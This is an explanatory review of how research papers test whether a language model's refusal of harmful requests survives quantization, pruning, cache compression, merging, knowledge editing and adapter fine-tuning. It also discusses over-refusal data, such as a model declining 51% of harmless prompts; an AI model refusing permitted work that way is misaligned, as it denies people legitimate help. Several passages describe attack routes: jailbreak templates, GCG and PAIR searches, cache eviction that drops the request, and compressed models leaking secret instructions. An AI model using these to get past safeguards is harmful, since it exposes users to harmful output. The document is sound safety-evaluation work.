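# How methods papers measure whether safety survives a change to a language model

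## Model changes, refusal and what it means to preserve safety

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Billions of learned numbers, called weights, determine which token comes next. The company that trains a chat model usually tests its safety before release, but people often run a changed version. Kaya (2026) points out in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* that the chat models on phones and laptops are mostly compressed copies of the one the developer evaluated. A third party may have made the copy with one command, and usually nobody tests anything beyond its capabilities.

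An intervention is any change to a finished model or to how a computer runs it. A build is one modified copy, made with one method and one set of settings. Papers that propose interventions often report that they preserve safety. Judging such a report requires some knowledge of what the interventions do to a model and how researchers measure refusal.

### Six kinds of intervention

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. *AWQ* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) gives the basic rule as Q(w) = Δ · Round(w/Δ), where the step Δ depends on the largest weight in a group and on the number of bits. For example, a 4-bit format like the one in *A 35B Hybrid-Attention Mixture-of-Experts Model on a 6GB 2011 GPU* (2026) allows whole numbers from −7 to 7, with one scale per group. If a group's weights are 0.70, −0.31, 0.12 and 0.04, the step is 0.70/7 = 0.10. The computer stores 7, −3, 1 and 0,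 and the model then calculates with 0.70, −0.30, 0.10 and 0. The file shrinks to about a quarter of its size. To limit the loss of precision, AWQ scales up the weights that multiply the largest inputs before rounding, while GPTQ, another common method, compensates for rounding errors as it goes. Many people who run models at home use GGUF files, which come in formats with names such as Q4_K_M.

Pruning sets weights to zero. Suppose a neuron with weights 0.1 and 0.5 computes 0.1 × 50 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5. Deleting the smaller weight leaves 0.5, and deleting the larger one leaves 5.0, so the size of a weight is a poor guide to its importance. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, therefore multiply each weight's size by the typical size of its input and delete the weights with the lowest scores. A 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model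 averaged 67.0% on seven standard tasks before pruning and 66.7% after losing half its weights. Other pruning methods remove whole layers and then retrain what is left.

Key-value cache compression does not change a model's weights. For every earlier token, a model stores a key vector and a value vector in each layer to avoid recomputing them, so this cache grows with the length of the text. *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (Chen, Geh and colleagues, 2025) describes methods that keep only some of the entries. If a prompt has 2,000 tokens and the cache has room for 500, an eviction policy selects the 1,500 whose entries will be discarded. *AnchorKV* (2026) explains how this can prevent a refusal. If the manipulative padding around a harmful request attracts most of the model's attention, the policy may discard the entries for the request itself, leaving too little to trigger a refusal.

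Merging combines models by adding and subtracting their weights. The difference between the weights of a specialised copy, such as one trained for mathematics, and those of its base model is a task vector, τ. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) introduced task vectors and also subtracted them to remove behaviours. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) gives the general recipe as θ_merged = θ_base + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + …, where each λ sets how strongly one skill counts. If a weight is 0.50 in the base, 0.60 in the mathematics model and 0.45 in a coding model, the task vectors hold +0.10 and −0.05 at that position, and with both λ at 0.6 the merged weight is 0.53. When updates have opposite signs, as they do here, the TIES method resolves the conflict by majority sign, after dropping small updates. DARE drops updates at random and enlarges the rest.

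Knowledge editing changes single facts. Part of a model behaves roughly like a lookup table: a vector k for the subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, goes into a weight matrix W, and a vector for the answer, Paris, comes out. To move the tower to Lyon, whose vector is v, an editor can use the update that Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, give for the method ROME:

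W_new = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying by k cancels the old answer and leaves v. The output for any other subject whose vector overlaps with k also shifts a little, and these shifts add up over thousands of edits. AlphaEdit tries to prevent this by restricting updates to directions that leave a sample of stored facts unchanged.

Adapter fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples but trains only a small add-on. The best-known version, *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), freezes the original matrix W₀, trains two thin matrices B and A, and adds their product to W₀: W = W₀ + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank (the width of the thin matrices) of 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

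All of these interventions except cache compression change the original weights, through either rounding errors or new training. The standard recipes are designed to save memory or to add a skill or a fact, without taking refusal into account. SafeLoRA is one exception. As *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes it, SafeLoRA compares a model's weights before and after safety training, treats the difference as the space that represents safety, and projects adapter updates into that space when they deviate too far from it.

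### Where refusal comes from

Pre-training teaches a model only to predict the next token, so the resulting base model has not been trained to refuse a request for bomb-making instructions. To produce an aligned model, developers then train the base model to follow instructions, suit human preferences and refuse harmful requests.

This later training seems to change mainly the first few tokens of the reply, according to *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). A model that opens with "I cannot" goes on to refuse, but if something makes it open differently, such as with "Sure, here is", it may well produce the harmful content. The paper also found that steering an unaligned model to start its replies with refusal phrases is enough to make it about as safe as an aligned one.

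If refusal depends on a few early tokens, an intervention that changes those tokens can change the whole reply without much effect on anything else. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found that fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples can make safety collapse while general ability declines only mildly. *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that quantization, by contrast, sometimes strengthens a model's tendency to refuse.

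Capability scores cannot replace a safety test. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examined 51 combinations of model and format. In nine of them, text quality stayed within two percentage points of the baseline or improved, while refusal of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points.

### Measuring refusal

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share that get a harmful, compliant answer. The two rates need not add up to 100%. Suppose a model refuses 70 of 100 harmful requests, answers 20 and produces garbled or irrelevant text for the other 10. If compression then turns 10 of the refusals into garbled text, the refusal rate drops to 60% and the ASR stays at 20%. A paper that reports only the refusal rate will therefore describe a loss of safety that does not appear in the ASR.

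Researchers usually label the replies automatically. Some use a keyword detector, a rule that counts a reply as a refusal if it contains a listed phrase such as "I'm sorry". Others use a judge, a second model that labels replies as refusing, complying, safe or harmful.

A model that refuses every request has a perfect refusal rate but is useless, so a full test also needs harmless requests. Refusing these is called over-refusal, and it often happens because they resemble harmful ones. A typical example is refusing to explain how to kill a frozen computer process.

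The prompts matter as much as the labels. A static test gives each model the same fixed list of harmful prompts. These may be blunt requests or may include jailbreaks, which wrap the request in text meant to get around refusal; *SafeStart* (2026) gives the example of a template that forbids the model to apologise. An adaptive attack searches for prompts that work on the model being tested. GCG, which Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran against merged models in *When Skills Meet Safety*, uses the model's gradients to find a string of characters to append to the request. In PAIR, a second language model keeps rewriting the request until the tested model complies or the budget runs out. Even a ready-made collection of strong jailbreaks is a static test, because its prompts do not adapt to the model.

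Five prompt sets recur in this literature. Their sizes here follow Kaya, Ma and colleagues, and Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*:

- AdvBench has 520 short, direct harmful instructions.
- HarmBench has 400 harmful behaviours in its standard text set, and its own classifier for scoring the replies.
- SORRY-Bench spreads its harmful requests over more categories than AdvBench and also brings its own judge.
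- XSTest has 450 prompts, of which 250 are safe and test for over-refusal; the rest are unsafe.
- WildJailbreak imitates the jailbreak tactics that real users try. Its evaluation set includes 210 harmless requests in the same style.

### Retained safety and absolute safety

A retention claim is the claim that a modified model is as safe as the model it was made from. To test it, a researcher gives both models the same prompts, with the same settings and scoring, and compares their rates of harmful compliance. The claim that a single model is safe requires a standard for how much harmful compliance is acceptable.

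A changed model can be as safe as the original and still be unsafe. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, one of the models in the study by Ma and colleagues, gave harmful answers to 48% of the HarmBench requests before any merging. A merged model that also scored 48% would pass a retention test but would still be a poor choice for a public chatbot. Excessive refusal can also persist. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026), a Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe prompts but also 51% of harmless ones. One way of retraining the pruned copy restored both behaviors.

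A build can fail a retention test without having become more dangerous. Kaya found that a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of a set of jailbreak prompts, compared with 45.0% for the original. But the copy also refused more of the harmless prompts written in jailbreak style. It had become more reluctant in general, without getting better at telling the two kinds of request apart.

Whether a change appears to preserve safety depends on which model is chosen as the original. When Kadadekar had no full-precision version of a model, the baseline was the most precise version available, so any harm from the first step of compression would not show up in the comparison. Choosing an original is also difficult for a merged model, because it has several parents that may not be equally safe. Ma and colleagues compare with the aligned base, which is a sensible choice for measuring what a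 practitioner loses by adding a skill to it.

### Four ways to be misled

A retention test can give the wrong answer because the scoring tool makes mistakes, the sample is too small or noisy, the prompts are too easy, or the test leaves out the kind of harm on which the model's behavior changed.

Abbas and colleagues write the measured change as the true change plus the change in the scoring instrument's error. A detector that does better than chance and errs equally often on both models can make a real difference look smaller, but it cannot create a false one. A false difference can appear when the error differs between the models. Suppose the original model and the changed model both refuse 80% of harmful requests, but a keyword detector recognises 90% of the original's refusals and only 75% of the changed model's, because the changed model words them differently. With no false alarms,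 the detector gives refusal rates of 72% and 60%, so the paper would report a 12-point loss of safety when the true refusal rate had not changed.

Refusal rates measured on small samples are imprecise even when every label is correct. A model that refuses 90% of some class of requests will usually score between 82% and 98% on a random 50 of them, so a test of that size can easily miss a five-point loss. The labels on individual prompts can also change when the model has barely changed. Kaya compared three models with 8-bit copies that made nearly identical predictions, using harmful requests where the reply already had a compliant opening. The judge's label changed on 3% to 10% of prompts, but the overall rates barely moved. Careful studies therefore separate the net shift, which is the difference between the two rates, from churn, which is the share of prompts whose label changes in either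 direction.

Easy prompts can hide a difference in safety between the original model and a changed build. If the original refuses 99% of blunt requests, a build with much weaker refusal may still refuse 99% of them, because even weak refusal is enough for blunt requests. Ma and colleagues merged a mathematics skill into two aligned models, and both sets of merges looked safe on plain HarmBench prompts. Public jailbreak templates then succeeded against the Qwen merges 66% to 76% of the time and against the Llama merges 22% to 24% of the time. Much of the weakness came from the Qwen base itself, so this is better evidence that plain prompts miss weaknesses than that merging causes them. Very hard prompts can also hide a difference, because a build can't do much worse than an original that already complies almost every time.

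The last problem is that safety tests leave out whole kinds of failure, which adding more prompts of the same kind will not fix. Kadadekar tested refusal, jailbreaks, truthfulness and bias, a broader set than most, and still lists privacy leaks, multi-turn attacks, the extraction of hidden prompts and all languages other than English as untested. At least one of these gaps matters in practice. Chen and colleagues found a failure that no list of harmful requests would have caught, in which models with a compressed cache could keep following a developer's standing instructions while revealing them to any user who asked, despite an explicit order to keep them secret.

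## What methods papers report about safety

When researchers propose a new way to compress, merge or edit a model, they test whether the model still performs its tasks, but they often leave others to test whether it still refuses harmful requests. A smaller group designs methods specifically to protect safety and tests it, mostly with fixed lists of openly harmful requests.

### Methods designed for other purposes

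*LLMCBench* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2024) compared seven widely used compression methods, including GPTQ and AWQ for quantization and Wanda and SparseGPT for pruning. It observed that earlier compression research had not compared methods on trustworthiness. Papers reported task performance and some measure of the computing resources used, but their models and datasets varied so much that even these numbers are hard to compare. The LLM-Pruner paper reports a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 12.62 for LLaMA-7B before any compression, while the OmniQuant paper reports 5.68. Other researchers later ran the safety tests of compressed models described in the previous section.

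Similarly, Ma and colleagues note that merging methods such as TIES and DARE do not optimise for alignment. Public model hubs now host tens of thousands of merged models.

*Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes three standard criteria for knowledge editing. Reliability means that the edited model gives the new fact, generalization means that it still does so when the question is rephrased, and locality means that its answers to unrelated inputs stay the same. Locality could in principle cover safety, since a request for bomb-making instructions is unrelated to an edit about the Eiffel Tower's location. But the two most common editing datasets, ZsRE and CounterFact, consist of facts, so a locality test built on them only checks whether the model's answers about other facts stay the same.

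A paper that reports only accuracy does not claim that safety was retained, so reporting only accuracy is not misleading in itself. But a reader who infers steady safety from steady accuracy can be badly wrong, as Kadadekar's results show.

### Methods designed to protect safety

SafeLoRA, SaLoRA and SafeMERGE are meant to preserve a model's safety training when someone fine-tunes the model with an adapter. Their papers report different kinds of evidence that the methods work.

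In *Safe LoRA*, Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama chat models on three kinds of data: 100 harmful examples, 1,000 dialogue summaries with those examples mixed in, and about 50,000 general instructions. They then asked the models harmful questions from 11 categories drawn from OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies. GPT-4 rated each reply from 1 (safest) to 5. To calculate the attack success rate (ASR), they used a keyword detector that counted every reply without a refusal phrase as a success, so garbled text would also count.

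With the SafeLoRA projection, Llama-2-7B-Chat averaged 1.055 on the five-point scale after training on the harmful examples. That is close to the best possible score of 1, but rare failures may barely change an average. A model would get the same average if 5.5% of its replies scored 2 and the rest scored 1 or, much more concerningly, if about 1.4% scored 5 and the rest scored 1.

In *SaLoRA*, Li, Si and colleagues (2025) protect safety by restricting what the adapter can change. They run about 300 harmful prompts, paired with safe responses, through the original model and record each layer's outputs. From these they compute U, a matrix whose columns are the main directions in which the outputs vary. A fixed module, C = I − UUᵀ, then removes the part of the adapter's output that lies along those directions. The adapter can still change the layer's output in every other direction, so the protection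 depends on how well the prompts represent harmful requests in general. It might not cover a kind of harmful request that the model processes along other directions.

The published results can't show which of the two methods works better. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* points out that the two papers used different harmful questions and different judges. They also adapted different layers and chose different adapter ranks, learning rates and numbers of training passes.

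Such choices can reverse a ranking. Hsu and colleagues report that SafeLoRA outperformed SafeInstruct, a defense that mixes safe answers to harmful prompts into the training data. *SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) compared the same two defenses and mostly found the opposite. On DirectHarm, one of its two sets of harmful prompts, SafeInstruct led to fewer unsafe replies than SafeLoRA in seven of eight combinations of model and task. The training data for SafeInstruct differed between the papers. The SafeLoRA paper added ten safety examples to 100 harmful ones, while *SafeMERGE* added 2,500 to harmless mathematics or biomedical questions.

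SafeMERGE uses SafeLoRA's check to find layers whose updates deviate too far from the safety space. It then blends in the matching layer of a second adapter instead of projecting those updates. The researchers trained this second adapter on safe answers to harmful prompts. They tested four Llama and Qwen models on DirectHarm and a second set, HexPhi, and scored each model by the share of its replies that the judge Llama Guard 3 flagged as unsafe. Scores from a second judge, ShieldGemma, showed similar trends.

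On Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning on mathematics raised the share of unsafe replies to DirectHarm from 11.3% to 28.3%, and SafeMERGE reduced it to 8.8%. On Llama-2-7B, the share rose from 5.0% to 27.8%, and SafeMERGE reduced it to 7.5%. Both results are good if the aim is to repair a fine-tuned model, but the second doesn't show that safety was retained, because the repaired model still gave 50% more unsafe replies than the original. Across all models, tasks and prompt sets, SafeMERGE scored better than the original model in 12 of 16 comparisons, and the four exceptions were all on Llama-2.

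A model may score better than the original only because it has become more reluctant in general, as Kaya's 4-bit Llama did. Djuhera and colleagues also ran IFEval and MMLU, which test instruction-following and general knowledge, and the scores barely moved. Neither tests for over-refusal, so this explanation remains possible. The researchers also chose some of the method's settings using DirectHarm results, so the scores on that set are somewhat optimistic.

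The SafeMERGE paper explicitly excludes jailbreaks because its subject is the loss of alignment through fine-tuning, and because jailbreak tests need separate attack software and more detailed auditing of replies. The second reason is a fair practical limit. The first is weaker, since fine-tuning could make a model more vulnerable to jailbreaks even if it still refuses direct requests. Tests that use only direct requests therefore support a narrower claim than the "safety alignment" in the paper's title.

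### Eight evaluations compared

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) blends chat models with their base models to reduce the chat models' overconfidence, and includes a safety check in an appendix. *SafeTuneBed* (Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla, 2025) presents a toolkit that runs different fine-tuning defenses on the same data and scores them the same way.

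The table below covers a few methods papers and a few evaluation studies, chosen for their variety, so it can't show how common any practice is. A dash means that the paper's description of its evaluation lists nothing of that kind.

| Paper | Safety prompts | Scoring | Jailbreaks | Over-refusal | Other harms | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu and colleagues (SafeLoRA) | Harmful questions in 11 categories | GPT-4, from 1 to 5; keyword detector | – | – | – | – |
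| Djuhera and colleagues (SafeMERGE) | DirectHarm, HexPhi | Llama Guard 3, checked with ShieldGemma | Excluded | – | – | – |
| Yang and colleagues (compression) | AdvGLUE, TruthfulQA | Accuracy | – | – | Truthfulness | – |
| Li and colleagues (editing) | TruthfulQA, ToxiGen | Accuracy | – | – | Truthfulness, hate speech | – |
| Hu and colleagues (blending) | ToxiGen, WMDP | Benchmark scores | – | – | Toxicity, hazardous knowledge | – |
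| Hossain and colleagues (toolkit) | AdvBench and a policy-based set; 150 replies from each for harm ratings | Keyword detector; GPT-4o-mini, from 1 to 5 | – | – | – | Significance markers |
| *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* | 1,840 prompts from SORRY-Bench, BeaverTails and XSTest | Llama Guard 3; SORRY-Bench judge | – | – | – | Spread across training settings |
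| Ma and colleagues (merging) | 400 HarmBench requests | HarmBench classifier and Llama Guard 3 must agree | GCG on 50 requests; templates; PAIR | – | – | Confidence intervals, significance tests |

None of the studies in the table reports over-refusal. One used XSTest, but only its 200 unsafe prompts, not the safe ones that test for over-refusal. *Position* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2026) describes the same gap in the wider literature on defenses, where many papers report capability benchmarks but not over-refusal. Compute is a poor reason to omit over-refusal tests. The paper notes that they need only one reply per prompt, whereas some jailbreak searches take hundreds of thousands of model runs for a single request.

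Jailbreak results are almost as rare. Ma and colleagues list six lines of work on safety-aware merging, including SafeMERGE, that evaluate safety with static tests on narrow sets of models or skills. They name one exception, EnchTable, which also reports results under dynamic attacks. In their own experiments, models with similar static scores differed widely under attack, which is a good reason to treat the omission as serious.

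Few of the papers report how precise their numbers are. Beyer and colleagues found that common safety datasets contain only 100 to 500 harmful prompts, that some evaluations use as few as 40, and that researchers rarely report uncertainty.

Beyer and colleagues also argue that small datasets make research cheaper and faster and are enough to demonstrate a large effect. This argument works for a new jailbreak that succeeds most of the time, but much less well for a claim that safety was retained, which means that the effect is close to zero. If a small test misses a real loss, a methods paper may report that safety was preserved.

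The reviews here describe tendencies and do not give the share of methods papers that test safety at all. The closest figure comes from Hossain and colleagues, who looked at 24 recent methods for preserving alignment during fine-tuning and found that more than 60% had been evaluated on a combination of datasets that no other method used. That figure measures how often evaluation set-ups differ among papers that already address safety, so it can't be used to estimate how many compression or merging papers leave safety out.

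SafeTuneBed is meant to fix the problem by testing every defense in the same experiment. It offers seven fine-tuning datasets, from sentiment labels to code, and can mix harmful examples into them. In the demonstration, Hossain and colleagues compare ordinary LoRA with three defenses, including SafeLoRA, on harmless data and on data with 5% or 30% harmful examples. MMLU and MT-Bench measure general ability. For safety, the toolkit reports a keyword-based ASR and an average harm rating.

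A shared experiment would have revealed the unequal treatment of SafeInstruct, which is enough to make the toolkit useful. But the toolkit also standardises some weak choices. Its default safety scores come from direct requests, it counts any reply without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, and its standard suites contain no over-refusal test. Unless researchers add their own tests as plug-ins, results from different papers will become easier to compare but will share these weaknesses.

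Part of the disagreement is about what a defense should preserve. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defenses, found that researchers use terms inconsistently. Some defenses search for hidden triggers that switch on bad behavior, while others are meant to maintain a model's general safety boundaries. The survey proposes the term "safety alignment drift" for changes in those boundaries, including both refusing too little and refusing too much. An evaluation without harmless prompts cannot detect the second kind of change.

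### What the word "safety" covers

The first two papers in the table measure how often a model gives harmful replies to harmful requests. The next three measure something else, although two of them call it safety and the third calls it trustworthiness.

Yang and colleagues divide trustworthiness into robustness, which they test with deliberately altered text from AdvGLUE, and truthfulness, which they test with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They divide the compressed model's accuracy on each test by the original's and combine the two ratios, r₁ and r₂, as a quadratic mean:

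score = 100 × √((r₁² + r₂²) / 2)

A score of 100 is meant to indicate no loss. If compression raises accuracy on the robustness test by 10% and lowers it on the truthfulness test by 10%, the score is 100 × √((1.21 + 0.81) / 2), or about 100.5. The score does not reflect the loss of truthfulness because a quadratic mean gives extra weight to the larger ratio. Neither ratio measures refusal.

The 2024 editing study is a clearer case because it draws an explicit conclusion about safety. Li and colleagues edited Llama-2, Mistral and other models with up to seven methods and concluded that even dozens of edits can compromise safety. They measured safety by multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA and accuracy on ToxiGen, where a model classifies statements as hateful or harmless. These are tests of knowledge and judgment. A model can recognise hate speech and still write it on request, and a damaged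 model can stop recognising it without becoming more willing to write it.

After 100 edits, safety scores improved for many methods. The researchers suspect that the editing had disrupted the models' internal knowledge. This is plausible, but it would mean that damage can look like an improvement, which makes the scores hard to interpret. At 10,000 edits, the models answered every input with an empty string or random characters. A refusal test would also be hard to apply to such a model, since empty replies are neither refusals nor harmful answers. The study is good evidence that heavy editing breaks models, but it provides little evidence about whether lightly edited models comply with harmful requests more often.

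Hu and colleagues combine ToxiGen with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects such as biological weapons. A lower WMDP score counts as safer. WMDP measures a model's knowledge, so a chat model that has hazardous knowledge but refuses to share it is rated less safe than one that lacks the knowledge but tries to answer any request.

When a paper reports that an intervention "preserves safety", readers need to check whether "safety" means refusals, truthfulness, the detection of hate speech or a lack of dangerous knowledge, because an intervention can affect one of these without affecting the others.

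### The base model as a safety floor

Hu and colleagues also argue that blending a base model with its instruction-tuned version brings no new risk to the community. If this argument worked, people who blend models would have much less need for safety testing. A coefficient λ sets the blend, from 0 for the pure base model to 1 for the pure instruction-tuned one. Moving towards the base model could undo safety training, but Hu and colleagues reply that the base model is a "safety floor", because anyone can already download it and any blend is "inherently at least as safe as the base model alone".

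The argument does not justify the word "inherently." A blend's weights lie between those of its two parent models, but its behavior does not have to lie between theirs, and the paper's main finding depends on this. On MMLU-Pro, a hard knowledge test, the Gemma-3-12B blend at λ = 0.4 scored 44.3%, while the base model scored 42.4% and the instruction-tuned model 39.8%. If a blend can outperform both parents on ordinary subjects, it can also outperform them on dangerous ones.

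The paper's safety scores also do not support the statement that no blend is less safe. On WMDP, 15 of the 18 blends scored worse than both the base model and the instruction-tuned model. On ToxiGen, all nine Qwen blends scored between 57.8 and 59.3, below the Qwen base model's 60.3. The differences are small, at most 2.6 points on either test, and the paper gives no confidence intervals, so some may be noise. The scores are compatible with the blends being about as safe as the base model on these two tests.

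The ToxiGen results for Gemma need particular caution because the base model and the first three blends all scored exactly 43.2. These models may have given the same answer to nearly every item, in which case the identical scores don't show how their safety changed.

The choice of comparison matters even more than these small differences. Someone who uses a blend in a chatbot would otherwise have used the instruction-tuned model, so that is the model whose safety the blend should retain. These are the paper's scores for Gemma-3-12B, with IFEval taken from its main blending method:

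| Model | ToxiGen (higher is safer) | WMDP (lower is safer) | IFEval (instruction-following) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, λ = 0 | 43.2 | 56.2 | 19.4 |
| Blend, λ = 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 47.5 |
| Blend, λ = 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 76.2 |
| Instruction-tuned, λ = 1 | 86.4 | 56.4 | 77.1 |

The blend at λ = 0.9 follows instructions almost as well as the instruction-tuned model, but its ToxiGen score is 28 points lower. For Qwen2.5-7B, the same small step towards the base model lowers the score by about 25 points. These blends fail the retention test by a wide margin when compared with the instruction-tuned models they would replace, even though they look like an improvement or a very small loss when compared with the base models.

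The base model may be the wrong reference point even for deliberate misuse. It follows instructions poorly, which limits how much help it gives. A blend could lose much of the safety training but keep most of the instruction-following. Hu and colleagues did not measure compliance with harmful requests, so their data can't confirm or exclude this.

The core of the argument is sound, because one more unsafe model may add little for a determined attacker who can already obtain an equally capable model with no safeguards. Public "abliterated" models, which are chat models with their refusal behavior removed, make this more plausible because they follow instructions equally well. But the argument only covers the extra risk from publishing a model. A chatbot operator can't use it to judge whether a blend will treat users as safely as the old model did. Hu and colleagues seem to accept this, since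 they also tell practitioners to run rigorous safety tests on any blend before using it.

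## Refusal rates before and after the change

In the standard before-and-after test, researchers put the same harmful prompts to the original model and the changed build and subtract one refusal rate from the other. With 200 prompts, the results might look like this:

| | Changed build refuses | Changed build does not refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Original refuses** | 150 | 20 |
| **Original does not refuse** | 10 | 20 |

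The original model refuses 170 of 200 prompts (85%) and the changed build refuses 160 (80%), a net loss of 5 points. The label changed on 30 prompts, which is a churn of 15%. The changed build no longer refuses 20 of the 170 prompts that the original refused, or 11.8%. Published audits use all three measures, and a reader who confuses them could think that two audits disagree when they do not. A changed label on a single prompt means less when the labels are noisy.

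Most of the larger audits study quantization, probably because anyone can compress an open model in many formats at little cost.

### Steady quality and falling refusal

Kadadekar tested six models with 1.2 to 7.6 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families. Of the 51 combinations of model and format, 40 are GGUF files, which range from FP16 (16 bits per weight, the uncompressed version) to Q2_K, the most heavily compressed. Five use AWQ and six use GPTQ, all at 4 bits. Six of the 51 are baselines, leaving 45 comparisons.

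Each combination answered up to 735 prompts that test quality, such as summaries and coding tasks, and 468 that test safety. The main quality measure was BERTScore, which compares the meaning of an answer with that of a reference answer. Kadadekar calls a build a "hidden danger" if its refusal rate falls by at least 10 points while its BERTScore rises, or falls by no more than 2 points. A developer who tests safety only if quality looks wrong would approve such a build.

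Nine builds met this rule, and a tenth came close, with a slightly larger loss of quality. Seven of the nine were among the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 142 v3* (2026), a self-published report on the same 51 combinations, gives refusal changes from both a keyword detector and a judge. The table shows eight of the ten flagged builds, with all changes in percentage points:

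| Build | BERTScore | Refusal (keywords) | Refusal (judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| llama3.2-1b, GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 | −44.29 |
| llama3.2-1b, AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 | −37.44 |
| phi-2, GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 | −28.06 |
| llama3.2-3b, AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 | −22.73 |
| llama3.2-3b, GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 | −21.82 |
| llama3.2-1b, Q3_K_S | +0.98 | −13.64 | −3.64 |
| qwen2.5-7b, Q2_K | +2.39 | −12.27 | −3.64 |
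| mistral-7b, Q2_K (near case) | −2.12 | −11.36 | −8.43 |

The other two are the AWQ and GPTQ builds of mistral-7b, whose refusal rates fell by 15.9 and 12.3 points while BERTScore fell by less than 1.5.

The refusal losses that Kadadekar lists match the keyword column. By the judge's labels, all three GGUF builds in the table lost less than 10 points, so the total of ten depends on the scoring tool. Kadadekar reports that relabelling by a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, changed none of the ten classifications, which is hard to reconcile with the first judge's figures for those three builds. Kadadekar does not list the llama3.2-3b model in the popular Q4_K_M format, although it lost exactly 10.00 points by keywords at steady quality and so meets the rule as worded. The evidence against the five AWQ and GPTQ builds in the table is much stronger, because each lost more than 20 points by both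 measures.

It is less certain that rounding the weights caused those losses. Banterhearts reports that the GGUF files ran in Ollama and the AWQ and GPTQ builds ran in Transformers, while both groups shared the same baselines. The comparison therefore changes both the format and the software. If the two programs prepared the prompts differently, refusal and BERTScore could both change even if rounding had no effect. An eight-point gain in quality after compression is strange enough that this is worth checking. Running an uncompressed copy in Transformers would separate the two causes.

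In the milder GGUF formats (Q8_0, Q6_K and Q5_K_M), no build's refusal rate changed by more than 2.73 points, according to the judge. Kadadekar treats Q5_K_M as a cautious lower limit but still recommends reviewing each model.

### Why quality scores cannot replace a safety test

A quality score could replace a safety test only if builds that kept their quality also kept refusing. Kadadekar looked for this relationship within each model by correlating three quality measures with six safety scores, both as raw levels and as changes from the baseline, for a total of 36 pairings. In every pairing, the correlation was positive for at least one model and negative for at least one other.

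For qwen2.5-1.5b, Banterhearts reports a correlation of +0.94 between the changes in BERTScore and refusal, so the two mostly fell together. For phi-2, the correlation was −0.69. A developer with a new model would have to run safety tests on several builds of it to learn which pattern to expect, so using the quality score would no longer save any work.

For the llama3.2-3b builds, a quality check could miss a large drop in refusal rate. Suppose a developer rejects any build whose BERTScore falls by more than 2 points. The AWQ build passes, although its refusal rate fell by 22.7 points. The Q3_K_S build fails because its BERTScore fell by 3.9 points, although its refusal rate rose by 18.6 points. That rise could include unnecessary refusals, so Q3_K_S isn't necessarily the better build.

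The mixed signs in all 36 pairings do not prove that the relationship reverses between models, because each correlation uses only five to eight builds. If quality and refusal were unrelated, all six models would share a sign in only one pairing out of 32, so chance would produce mixed signs in about 35 of the 36. The mixed signs do count against a strong positive relationship that holds for every model, which a quality-based safety check would require. The hidden-danger builds are better evidence, because a single build that keeps its quality and stops refusing is enough to refute the rule.

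Multiple-choice questions about safety have the same weakness. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B and an abliterated copy, which had been altered to remove refusals. Both scored 73.9% on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test. When the models wrote their own answers to provocative questions, 93.1% of the original's replies were safe, compared with 63.3% of the copy's. A test that cannot detect the deliberate removal of refusals is unlikely to detect a partial loss from compression.

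### A screen based on the wording of refusals

Kadadekar also proposes a quick check for deciding which builds need full safety testing. Aligned models tend to open their refusals with the same few phrases, and builds that lose refusals often lose this uniformity too. The Refusal Template Stability Index (RTSI) uses four features of a model's refusals: how many share the most common opening, how many openings are distinct, how evenly the openings are spread, and how long the refusals are. The index is a weighted sum,

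RTSI = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + w₄φ₄

where each φ is the size of one feature's change from the baseline, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across the study. The weights are larger for features that correlate more strongly with lost refusals. In the GPTQ build of llama3.2-1b, the share of refusals with the most common opening fell by 33.5 points and refusals grew by 68 tokens on average. Its RTSI was 0.43, which is in the high-risk band.

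With a cut-off of 0.10, the index sent all ten flagged builds to safety testing and labelled 23 of the 45 builds low-risk. The result held when Kadadekar left out each build in turn and recalculated the weights. But the four features and the cut-off came from the same 45 builds, so the index could do worse on new ones. With only ten flagged builds, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate extends down to 72%.

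It is also unclear how much work the index saves. A developer can calculate it only after putting harmful prompts to both models and identifying the refusals, which already provides the refusal rates. The index may be useful as an extra warning sign when refusals change form before they become rarer, but, as Kadadekar acknowledges, it cannot show that a low-risk build is safe.

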